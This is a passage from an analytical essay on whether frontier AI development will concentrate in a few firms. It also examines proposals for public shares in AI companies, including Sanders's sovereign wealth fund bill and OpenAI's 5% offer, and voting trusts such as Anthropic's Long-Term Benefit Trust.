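### What favours fewer firms

Developing a frontier model costs a great deal up front, while serving each additional customer costs little. Suppose all the firms in the market together earn $200 billion a year that can go toward development. If staying at the frontier costs each firm $20 billion a year, the market can support ten equal firms, but at $50 billion it can support only four. The number of firms it can support therefore falls only if development costs grow faster than the money available to pay for them.

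The computing power used to train leading models has roughly quadrupled each year, according to research that Akimitsu cites, although spending grows more slowly because chips improve. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* argues that the cost of computing power, the structure of the supply chain and the industry's belief that bigger is better all favour established companies. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, regards the emphasis on size as partly a choice. In the institute's *What If Tech Execs Don't Really Need All These Data Centers*, she says that more efficient methods exist, but that the big cloud companies have dominated the labs for a decade. Those companies can afford very large models more easily than smaller competitors can.

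Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, said in December 2025 that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI computing, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). Even a well-funded newcomer may need years to match a company that already has data centres with electricity, because a new American power plant now waits about five years for a connection to the grid, compared with less than two in 2008.

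Established companies also reach customers more easily. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) points out that most people use one general-purpose assistant for everything, so a small developer can build the best model for, say, legal research and still struggle to find users. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* adds that large technology companies lock customers into their existing products. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) compares this with the internet, where companies that had grown through open standards later built closed services on top of them.

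The greatest threat to competition would come from AI that speeds up AI research. A six-month lead stays at six months if the leader and its rivals improve at the same rate, but it grows if the leader's better models also make its researchers faster. A SmarterX company blog post takes the extreme view that the lead becomes insurmountable once a model starts improving itself. That would happen only if rivals lacked access to comparable models. If the leader sells its best model, rivals can use it too unless the terms of sale prevent them, so the leader has a larger advantage when it keeps that model to itself.

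The evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October finding deserves more weight because it drew on an internal index of capabilities, whereas Kavukcuoglu spoke in an interview.

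### What favours more firms

Open-weight models are the main obstacle to a lasting monopoly. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produced), it cannot take them back or control what others charge to run the model. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that on 3 December the best open-weight model on the Progress Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese lab Moonshot. Moonshot had published the weights less than two weeks after releasing the model.

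American companies have been quick to adopt Chinese open-weight models. In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were using them, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs see this as a security risk and want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. If Congress agreed, the ban would protect the leading American AI firms from some of their cheapest competition. Chinese labs could also stop releasing the weights of their best models. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max when it launched the model in November, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

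Cheap models also limit what the leaders can charge for ordinary work. Meta's Muse Ember scored 36 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, compared with 44 for its Muse Wonder, but cost about a fiftieth as much per task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, however, so customers with harder tasks may have few alternatives. Meta has spent heavily and is still well behind on this measure, which suggests that the leaders have fewer close rivals than a list of frontier firms implies.

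Software could make it easier for customers to combine models. Quirke and colleagues, several of whom work for the model-routing company Martian, propose a system in which "judge" models assess what each model does well and a "router" sends each question to the most suitable one. A small firm with one excellent specialised model could then win business without building a general assistant. But a popular router could itself become a gatekeeper, because whoever runs it decides which models get customers.

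Competition is therefore strongest for models that are good enough for everyday work and weakest for the most capable ones. The leading labs have stronger models they have not released, so their competitors are further behind than public comparisons show.

### A financial bust

Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like the railway crashes could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. American railway construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896 (Fortune, 2026). In the early 1870s, spending peaked at $400 million a year, nearly 5% of GDP. Many railways went bankrupt after the Panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track (Princeton CITP, *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*).

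If those seven groups were equal in size, they would add only about 635 points to a national HHI. The railway industry could therefore look competitive on that index even though many of its customers, such as farmers with only one railway nearby, faced a monopoly.

Investors used to think AI was safer than the railways because Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon paid for much of the construction out of their profits. West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that the investment was becoming riskier and relied increasingly on complex and opaque financial instruments. These four companies could probably still survive a crash more easily than the independent labs. OpenAI has already had to lower its fundraising target. Anthropic has raised far more money, but its spending commitments to Google and Amazon exceed $230 billion. If its revenue collapsed, it would owe that money to two of its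 largest shareholders, who might accept more shares, technology or staff instead.

Merger law might not stop the largest AI firms from combining. Based on the OpenRouter figures, a merger of the two largest model providers would raise the index by about 600 points to roughly 1,750, still below the 1,800 threshold. The 30% rule would probably catch that merger, but a company can sometimes defend buying a competitor by showing that the competitor would otherwise fail. The lawyers quoted in Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option* also see the Justice Department's new option as friendly to business.

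A strong firm may not need a merger to gain a rival's key staff. In August 2024 Google rehired the two founders of the chatbot company Character.AI and hired about 30 of its researchers, while the company continued to exist. Fortune (2024) compares this with Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Amazon's deals with Adept and Covariant. After a crash, such deals would be cheaper and staff would be more willing to move.

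A bust could also help newcomers, who might buy data centres and hire researchers at low prices. Princeton CITP suggests that open-weight models could remain useful after an AI crash, as railway track outlasted the companies that laid it. But AI chips lose value much faster than track, and a downloaded model falls behind if nobody pays to train its successor. Wheeler's argument is plausible mainly because the likely buyers are already large and profitable, though regulators can still block the purchases they know about.

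### A safety slowdown

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each lab fears that if it stops alone, the others will overtake it. An agreement would remove that fear, but it might also protect the companies that are ahead when it takes effect. SmarterX reports that critics call this regulatory capture, because the labs could use safety rules to shut out open models and competitors. Some chatbot subscribers have sued over an alleged slowdown agreement.

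Whether a slowdown preserves the leaders' position depends on what it restricts. If all developers must stop at a certain level of capability, and the leader reaches it six months before its nearest rival, the rival catches up six months later. In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which developers could pass only by showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Such limits could narrow the gap between firms if companies that are behind may keep advancing to the same level and can afford to prove that their models are safe.

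A freeze on new large training runs would favour the leading firms, since they would keep their better models and nobody else could build an equivalent. Expensive licences would also favour them, because Google could easily afford a $500 million safety assessment and most start-ups could not. A ban on open-weight models would remove the leaders' cheapest competitors, although it might be justified if those models were dangerous enough.

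Even a well-designed limit would leave the leading firms with their customers, data centres and cash. Critics are right that safety rules can entrench established companies, which is a reason to examine each rule. But a slowdown would not necessarily increase concentration, and an unrestricted race could also increase it if AI research began to accelerate inside one firm.

### What would show that a lead is durable

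The most useful measure is how long competitors take to match a model. If open-weight developers needed six months to match one generation, a year to match the next and 18 months for the one after, the lead would be growing. A lag that stayed at six months would suggest that the leader has to keep spending to stay ahead. The comparison should include long, open-ended tasks as well as standard tests, because developers can train a model to match a rival's test scores without making it as useful.

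Falling prices don't necessarily show competition, since computing may simply have become cheaper. A clearer sign that customers were locked in would be a firm that charged well above its costs, including training, and kept its customers after a rival offered an equally good model for less. A large and stable share of direct sales would also suggest lock-in, but the OpenRouter data don't measure that.

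If well-funded companies repeatedly failed to reach the frontier, that would also be evidence that concentration will last. Meta's position in late 2026 is a hint of this, but one company's difficulties could come from its own mistakes. Several such failures over two or three generations of models, with the same firm in the lead throughout, would be much stronger evidence.

The earliest sign of a permanent lead might be that one firm's research keeps accelerating while its rivals, which cannot use its unreleased models, continue at their old pace. Outsiders could not easily detect this from released models alone. They would need to know how much faster the firm's researchers work with its best internal model than with models anyone can buy.

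## The case for giving the public shares

A company's directors can see its unreleased models and how much those models speed up its research, information that outsiders don't have. A public body with enough shares to elect directors could learn that one firm was pulling ahead of its rivals before this showed in its products. Of the arguments for a public stake, this one bears most directly on concentrated power. Supporters also argue that the public helped create AI's value, and that owning shares would give it more of that value than taxing profits would.

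### Common knowledge, taxes and votes

Senator Bernie Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* (*New York Times*, June 2026) that AI models learned from books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations, and that AI companies took most of this material without permission or payment. He regards this material as a public resource worth far more than oil, and concludes that the public should share in the wealth it generates.

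This is a good reason to think that AI companies owe somebody something, but it is less clear that they owe it to every American. Much of the material came from other countries, and a novelist whose books went into a model has a stronger claim than a neighbour who never published a word. Royalties would pay the novelist directly. Sanders could reply that nobody can work out how much one book contributed to a model, so paying everyone is the best available approximation. But the argument doesn't justify the figure of 50%, and it is weaker for the chip and robot companies his bill also covers, because their products depend much less on other people's writing.

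Another argument is that public shares can capture gains that taxes miss or reach only later. Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion but spends so much on growth that it reports no taxable profit. It would owe nothing under the 21% federal tax on corporate profits, and its shareholders would pay tax on a rise in the share price only when they sold. A public fund with 5% of the shares would own $50 billion of stock immediately, and $100 billion if the company doubled in value. A company may also be able to move profits to a low-tax country, but it cannot pay a dividend to other holders of the same kind of share without paying the fund too.

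However, the fund would receive cash only when the company paid a dividend or the fund sold shares. A tax on AI use would raise money immediately, but it would also fall on companies that were losing money, and they would pass some of the cost on to customers. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) mentions a tax on tokens, the units of text that models process, as an alternative to public shares. Shares are the better instrument if AI profits arrive late and are very large, but a tax is better if people need help soon.

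Votes could give the public a say before a company acts. Regulators often deal with a model after a company has trained it, whereas a director can object while the training run is still a budget proposal. Sanders wants the government to use its votes and board seats to block harmful decisions and push for helpful ones. But shareholders do not normally vote on whether to release a model, and a director in the minority can question a decision but cannot block it. A small stake with a board seat may therefore give the government information, but it would need a large stake to have a veto. A government that owns part of a company it regulates also has a conflict of interest.

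### From a promise to a tax

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed the Windfall Clause, an advance promise by AI companies to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. They had in mind profits of around 1% of the world's economic output, which would now be more than $1 trillion a year. They thought companies might sign because the promise costs little while such profits still look unlikely. The clause needs no new law, but a company can refuse to sign, and the public receives no shares or votes.

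Sam Altman suggested a compulsory version in 2021. As Gardels recounts in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, companies above a certain valuation would give a public fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year. If the fund kept all its shares, the other shareholders would own 0.975ⁿ of the company after *n* years. The fund would own about 22% after ten years and half after about 28.

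The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz have since proposed a tax that generative AI companies would pay in their own stock. Sanders's bill has the same basic form, but it collects the whole amount at once and adds a public body to vote the shares.

### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to the treasury or to citizens. Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the Senate on 18 June 2026. It would create such a fund inside the US Treasury to hold shares in AI companies.

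#### Which companies would pay

The tax applies to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. Companies under common ownership count as one. The definition of AI covers large data centres, the chips and computers that go into them, advanced robotics, and the development, distribution or sale of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The Treasury would adjust the number of operations each year as training methods improved. The $200 million threshold is low enough to include data-centre landlords, server makers and robotics companies that are not frontier AI firms.

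A company that also does other business must first separate its AI business from the rest. It has 90 days to do this, and the tax is due when it finishes or when the deadline passes, whichever comes first. After that, the AI company may not run, own or finance any non-AI business, share directors with one, or have an owner that does anything else. Google would have to split its models and data centres from its advertising business, even though its search engine now depends on those models.

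The rule on owners would also affect large technology companies' stakes in AI labs. Amazon's retail business could not keep the company's 14.6% stake in Anthropic, although a separate Amazon data-centre company perhaps could, since the bill lets AI companies own shares in one another. Read literally, the rule would stop SoftBank and ordinary investment funds from holding shares in OpenAI, which is probably not what Sanders intends.

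Moving abroad would be difficult. A foreign company that bought an American AI company would generally be taxed as American if the AI company's old shareholders owned more than half of the buyer, or if the buyer's managers stayed in the United States and it did substantial business there.

#### How many shares they would hand over

Sanders describes the tax as a one-time 50% tax on stock, which could mean either that a company issues new shares equal to half its existing ones or that the fund ends up owning half the company. If a company has *N* shares and issues *x* new ones to the fund, the fund owns *x* / (*N* + *x*) of the company. A company with 100 shares would therefore give the fund a third by issuing 50 more, but would have to issue 100 to give it half.

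The bill requires the Treasury to hold 50% of all shares immediately after the company pays, and the company may pay only with newly issued shares, so a company with 100 shares would issue another 100. If it underpaid, it would owe enough to bring the fund's stake to 60%, or 150 new shares in total.

The new shares must also match the company's existing classes of stock. This greatly affects control, as in the earlier example of a founder whose 14 shares out of 100 carry ten votes each.

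| New shares issued to the fund | Founder's money | Founder's votes | Fund's money | Fund's votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 62% | – | – |
| 50, matching the existing classes | 9% | 41% | 33% | 33% |
| 100, matching the existing classes (the bill) | 7% | 31% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 with one vote each | 7% | 43% | 50% | 31% |
| 100 with no votes | 7% | 62% | 50% | 0% |

With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any proposal that needed a majority, but it could not pass one if every other shareholder opposed it. Many small shareholders in listed companies never vote, so half of all votes would usually win. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* describes a 50% stake as effectively federal control, which is about right for a company like Meta.

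The effect is much harder to predict at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's co-founders hold a majority of the vote through a Class F share. The fund would presumably receive a matching share, but the bill doesn't specify how the two holders would divide the class's 50.1% of the vote if they disagreed. Owning half of a company's stock also wouldn't necessarily give the fund half of the board seats, because it gets only as many directors as its shares entitle it to elect. A trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, and the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's. If those powers belong to a class of stock, the fund would receive a matching block of that class. Otherwise, it could own half of either company and still have little say over who runs it.

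Although the tax is called "one-time", it continues after the first payment. Whenever a company issues more shares, including shares for its staff, it must issue the same number to the fund. If the company in the example, which now has 200 shares, sold ten more to new investors, it would also have to give the fund ten, bringing the total to 220. The fund would still own half, and each round of fundraising would dilute the other shareholders about twice as much as it does today. This is one reason critics expect the bill to discourage investment.

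#### Who would vote them

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint seven commissioners with the Senate's consent, choosing four from the Senate majority leader's lists and three from the House Speaker's. One would represent labour, and others would have experience in investment, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. No more than four could belong to one party.

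Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* calls the lists bipartisan. That is generous, because a party that controlled both chambers would write all seven lists, though its leaders would have to consult senior committee members from both parties for five of the seats.

Commissioners would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not own shares in AI companies, could not have worked for one in the two years before their appointment, and could not join one for five years after they left.

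The commission must promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors it chooses must do the same, even when these goals conflict with the company's financial interests, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so. This mandate is unusual because most public investment funds exist to earn a return. The bill doesn't rank the goals, so a director deciding whether to delay a risky model could cite public safety for the delay and solvency against it.

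Giving all the public directors the same mandate also worries supporters of competition. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, points out that American law already bars one person from serving as a director of two competing firms, because such a director could coordinate them. The bill prohibits the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the public directors have identical instructions. The objection is strongest for prices and output. If the directors all insisted on the same safety test, they would also be coordinating their companies, but many people would want them to. The commission would have to publish its votes at least every quarter, which would reveal an obvious pattern in the votes but not what directors said to each other.

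#### What people would receive

Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs, on direct payments and on services such as health care, education and housing. Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at June 2026 valuations. Five per cent of that is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people. Any money that Congress spent on services would reduce the direct payments.

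Most of the $7 trillion would have to come from companies other than the independent labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, including its rocket business, were together worth about $4.1 trillion at their latest completed funding round or listing, and half of that is about $2.1 trillion. The other $5 trillion or so depends on chip makers such as Nvidia and on the AI businesses of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Those AI businesses have no market price of their own because they have not yet been separated from their parent companies.

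Cash is a bigger difficulty. For the fund to receive $350 billion in dividends on half the shares, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because the other shareholders would receive the same amount per share. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, told Semafor that he expects no normal dividends from AI companies "for a very long time".

The bill bars payouts that would force the fund to sell shares, although the commission could presumably choose to sell. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in a decade, and it would lose its veto. The commission's directors could instead press the companies to pay larger dividends, which would leave less money for new data centres. Sanders might not mind that, since he has said Americans must be able to slow AI down.

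His office adds that if AI companies lost value, they would bear the losses and the government would not. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, so in that sense it could not lose money. But if share prices halved, the annual payment would fall to about $515, and households that had come to rely on it would feel the loss.

Existing shareholders would fund the public's stake, because their share of each company would be halved. They include founders and venture capitalists, but also employees and the public pension funds that Sanders cites as large holders of American stock. The OpenAI Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 13%. Investors who have bought Anthropic shares since its Nasdaq listing in November would also see their stakes halved. The public would therefore pay for part of its own stake, although people who own no stock would still gain.

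### OpenAI's fund and its offer of 5%

OpenAI had proposed a Public Wealth Fund in an April 2026 policy paper, two months before Sanders introduced his bill. The fund would give every citizen a stake in growth driven by AI. It could invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. The paper left governments and companies to decide together where the initial money would come from. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that accompanies the paper, calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

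A fund that also held shares in other industries would be safer than Sanders's, because a crash in AI stocks would do it less damage. But a fund that held only AI shares might offer better insurance against unemployment. If AI companies prospered by replacing workers, the fund would be worth most when those workers needed it.

On 2 July the *Financial Times* reported a more definite offer, in which OpenAI proposed giving the government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its $852 billion valuation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*. OpenAI would donate the shares to a fund loosely modelled on Alaska's, and hoped other leading AI companies would give up similar stakes.

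Divided equally, $42.6 billion is a one-time gift of about $125 in stock for each American, whereas Sanders's proposal would pay $1,000 every year. If a fund paid out 5% of its value each year, OpenAI's gift would provide about $6 a person annually. A matching 5% gift from Anthropic, at the $1.5 trillion valuation of its listing, would add only about $11 a year. OpenAI's offer is also much smaller than the 2.5% levy Altman once suggested, which would have collected about as much in two years and then continued.

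The offer came while the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, which made some people suspicious. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that it looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration. The Next Web saw it as a hedge against Sanders's much larger bill. Neither motive would make the shares worth less to the public, but a government that wanted their value to rise might be readier to approve a release. Altman had raised the idea with the administration in early 2025, long before the bill or the delay, so the timing of the offer is weak evidence about why he first thought of it.

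### The administration's designs

Donald Trump discussed the idea in public before the 5% offer became known. In early June he said a stake in AI companies could be "a partnership with the American public" and would make people rich. Industry supporters had stakes of 1% to 5% in mind, according to Axios (2026). Even 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion (Axios, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, 2026).

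Trump's approach differed from Sanders's mainly in being voluntary. NOTUS, which first reported the talks, described plans for companies to give the government shares and for the government to use the returns to benefit the public, perhaps by paying every household a dividend. It was unclear how this would work legally. The government had already bought stakes in at least ten companies, but it acquired its stake in the chip maker Intel under an existing subsidy law. A deal with AI labs would probably need a new act of Congress.

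Officials disagreed about where the shares should go. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, favoured using them to fund Trump Accounts, investment accounts the government sets up for children. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, preferred a sovereign wealth fund. In February 2025, Trump had ordered officials to plan a general fund of that kind, but none existed by June 2026, according to Columbia Gorge News. Semafor reports that officials had dropped that plan because of concerns about the national debt.

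The choice between Bessent's and Lutnick's designs is partly a choice about control. A sovereign wealth fund keeps the shares together, so its manager could vote them as a block. Accounts divide them among millions of children, who could not vote them together unless someone did so for them. Accounts would therefore limit a president's influence over AI companies, but they would also make it harder for the public to restrain the founders.

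Most of the industry was unenthusiastic. Executives at Microsoft and Meta responded coolly, and an AI lobbyist told Semafor that even companies that praised the idea would make no real effort to bring it about. Some Republicans disliked it too. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming called it a "head-scratcher". Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, thought the proposed stakes were far too small and, like Sanders, wanted 50%.

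### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026), published in June, recommends different measures for different levels of unemployment. At about 5% unemployment, which is roughly normal, it recommends expanding the accounts for children into "universal pre-distributive capital accounts". "Pre-distributive" means that people receive capital before AI makes others rich, instead of waiting for taxes to redistribute the gains. Young adults and workers in the jobs most exposed to AI would have priority, and they could withdraw money to retrain or move house.

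Shares in AI companies would be one way to fund the accounts. That would require a rule change, because the accounts can hold only certain investments. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes widening what they may hold. According to the framework, the accounts would grow slowly and would not help somebody who lost their job soon, so it proposes unemployment insurance and wage insurance for that person instead.

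Anthropic is more cautious about sovereign wealth funds. It lists them among measures that might become necessary if unemployment passed its historical peaks, and says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for that situation. Sanders's bill overstates the agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk when it lists them as industry leaders who support an AI sovereign wealth fund. OpenAI proposed a fund but not a 50% tax, Anthropic has treated a fund as a possibility to study, and the bill quotes Musk only on government cheques, which need not involve shares.

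Anthropic has apparently not negotiated over a stake. An unnamed source familiar with the matter told Reuters on 2 July that the company and the administration had not discussed one, and an unnamed source told NOTUS much the same in June. Anthropic declined to comment. Tom's Hardware reported that Google and Meta had also shown no sign of joining OpenAI's scheme.

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

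None of these plans had become law by early December. Sanders's bill, S. 4825, went to the U.S. Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. BillTrack50 (2026) lists him as the only sponsor and records no later action. Roll Call (2026) judged in June that the bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but unfinished bills expire with the old Congress, so Sanders will have to reintroduce his. The president could veto it, and supporters would then need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. The bill may not be Sanders's first priority, since *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he plans to seek a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence in the new year.

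OpenAI's talks with the administration were very preliminary in July, and no agreement has become public since. OpenAI has not yet listed, so it could still give away shares before it has public investors who might object. Anthropic is now listed and would have to explain a gift of 5% to its new shareholders.

### What Alaska and Norway show

Sanders presents his fund as an American version of two successful ones. Norway's holds more than $2 trillion. Alaska's holds more than $89 billion and has paid residents a yearly dividend for decades. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

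The Alaskan and Norwegian funds both began with a resource that the state already controlled. Alaska owned the land under its largest oil field, and Norway had claimed the oil beneath its continental shelf before anyone found any. Each could set terms before a company drilled, then invest part of the proceeds elsewhere, as both did. In AI, private investors have already paid for the data centres and own the companies, so the government would have to take shares from them or persuade them to give some up. Cameron (2026) similarly argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that Silicon Valley companies differ too much from the industries behind these funds for the model to fit.

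Sanders would answer that human knowledge was a public resource too, and that the companies never asked for permission to use it. But training a model on a book doesn't use the book up, as pumping oil depletes a well. Living authors and publishers also own the copyright to much of the material. The comparison with oil therefore works better as an argument about fairness than as a claim that the government already owned the knowledge. A government can tax a resource it doesn't own, but whether this particular tax is legal is a separate question.

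The AI fund would also start much smaller per person, at about $20,600, compared with about $360,000 for Norway's fund and $120,000 for Alaska's. To match Alaska's 2025 dividend, it would have to pay out 5% of its value. That dividend was less than 1% of the Alaska fund's value, although the state also uses the fund to pay for public services. Norwegian governments aim to spend about 3% of their fund each year.

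Alaska and Norway set up their funds to save and share money, and neither fund tries to run the companies it invests in. An AI fund could likewise accept non-voting shares, which the companies would resist less than voting shares. This would share the wealth that AI companies create without changing who controls them. In the worked example, a fund that received 100 new non-voting shares would take half of every dividend, and the founder's share of dividends would fall from 14% to 7%, but the founder would still have 62% of the votes. OpenAI's offer would change even less, because the Foundation would still choose the directors even if the public owned 5% of the stock.

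## The case for placing votes in a trust or foundation

A voting trust changes who votes a company's shares without changing who receives the dividends. By contrast, a public fund with non-voting shares could collect half of a company's dividends without having any control over it.

### How a voting trust works in Delaware

Many large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are Delaware corporations. Under section 218 of Delaware's corporation law, one or more shareholders can transfer their shares by written agreement to trustees, who become the registered owners. The former holders usually receive certificates that entitle them to the dividends. The company receives a copy of the agreement, which any shareholder may inspect.

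The agreement can give the trustees every shareholder vote or reserve some decisions, such as a merger, for the former holders. If the agreement has no rule for settling disagreements among several trustees, the majority decides. But trustees have only the powers of shareholders. They can elect directors and approve or reject a merger, but the board and the managers run the business. Trustees who opposed the release of a model would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

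Delaware used to limit voting trusts to ten years at a time, but since 1994 they have been allowed to last for any period the agreement sets. A shareholder who joins one normally cannot take the votes back early, but can usually cancel an ordinary proxy, which is permission for someone else to vote. The agreement also determines who, if anyone, can end the trust early.

A company can achieve much the same thing by creating a special share. Two families had equal votes in the supermarket chain Giant Food, so the company issued its lawyer one share that elected a tie-breaking director and had almost no claim on profits. In *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966), the Delaware Supreme Court held that this was lawful and not a voting trust, because the existing shares kept their votes. By then the lawyer had become the company's president, with one family's support and against the other's wishes. Anthropic's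 trust relies on this kind of share.

### Taking control from founders without giving it to the state

A founder with a large stake gains if a risky model succeeds, while much of the harm from a failure would fall on other people. Trustees who own no shares have less reason to take that risk. Like public shareholders, they can act through the directors they elect, often before a regulator could. They can also respond to a danger nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

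A public stake gives votes to political appointees, who are poor protection against a president who wants to misuse AI. Independent trustees would be an obstacle to both such a president and a founder with similar ambitions. A trust also costs taxpayers nothing and doesn't dilute other shareholders.

But a trust still leaves a few people in charge. Standard Oil's owners used a trust to concentrate control of their industry. Trustees with no money at stake may manage a company badly, and they face the same competition from other labs as a founder does. The case for a trust therefore depends on who chooses the trustees and whether anyone can stop them from doing their job.

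### Trusts that outsiders required

#### Howard Hughes and TWA

In 1960 Howard Hughes's company, Hughes Tool, owned about 78% of the airline TWA. TWA needed to borrow about $165 million, largely for jet aircraft. The lenders did not trust Hughes to run the airline, so they insisted that Hughes Tool put its shares in a voting trust for ten years. The lenders chose two of the trustees and Hughes chose one.

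The airline soon had a new president, and in 1961 it sued Hughes Tool. Hughes could not dismiss the trustees who had taken over the airline, but he kept his economic interest and sold the shares for about $546 million in 1966. His creditors had picked most of the trustees, which made them independent of Hughes but not neutral, because the creditors wanted a well-run airline that could repay its debts.

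#### Railway mergers

A large American railway needs permission from the Surface Transportation Board, the federal railway regulator, before it can take control of another. The review can last more than a year. In the meantime, the buyer can pay the target's shareholders if it places the shares in a trust, so that it owns the railway without running it. The trustee must not share officers or directors with the buyer, or have other business with the buyer that might suggest control. If the Board rejects the merger, the buyer has to sell the shares.

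In August 2021 the Board unanimously refused to let Canadian National use such a trust to buy Kansas City Southern. It found that the trust would not be in the public interest, because it might weaken competition and a forced sale could do harm if the Board later rejected the merger. Even when a trustee casts the votes, a company that receives a competitor's profits has less reason to take that competitor's customers. The same reasoning applies to Amazon's and Google's largely voteless stakes in Anthropic.

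The Board did accept a trust for Canadian Pacific's rival bid, and it approved that merger in 2023. The trustee was independent of the buyer, which was what the Board cared about, but he had once been chief executive of Kansas City Southern, the company whose shares he voted.

#### Foreign-owned defence contractors

An American company with foreign owners may need a voting trust or a proxy agreement before it can do classified work. In a voting trust, the foreign owner transfers its shares to trustees. Under a proxy agreement, it keeps the shares but gives up most of the votes. The Defense Department must approve the trustees or proxy holders, who must be American citizens with security clearances and no previous ties to the company or its owner.

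The people who hold the votes run the company without instructions from the owner, who can usually veto only a few decisions, such as a merger, the sale of the business or a bankruptcy filing. The owner cannot simply replace them with friendlier people. If the owner interferes, the government can suspend the company's clearance, which may cost the company most of its revenue.

This is the closest of the three precedents to what an AI trust would need, because it protects the public from a company's owner. But the trustees have the fairly narrow task of keeping secrets and technology away from a foreign parent. By contrast, a trustee who had to weigh profit against the long-term interests of humanity could defend almost any decision. The older trusts also had powerful backers. TWA's lenders could withhold money, and federal agencies could refuse a merger or a clearance, so an owner who ignored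 the trustees had a lot to lose.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its trust voluntarily. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the design as the company's outside lawyers, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust is a "purpose trust", which Delaware allows to pursue a goal instead of serving particular beneficiaries. Its goal is to make sure Anthropic pursues profit and also develops AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

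#### Shares and seats

The trust holds the only Class T share, which has no economic rights and, as Lichtenberg notes, no expiry date. In 2023 the trust used it to elect one of five directors. The number it could elect rose as time passed and the company raised money, and it now elects and can remove four of the seven directors.

A trust can lose its majority on a board when one of its seats is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post about the charter in force before the listing, reports that one of the trust's directors resigned in May and that the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, with the chief executive entitled to break most ties. For about five months, the trust's directors could therefore have lost a vote to the managers they were supposed to oversee.

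#### Trustees

Anthropic chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. When Anthropic filed to go public, one of the five places was vacant. The four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

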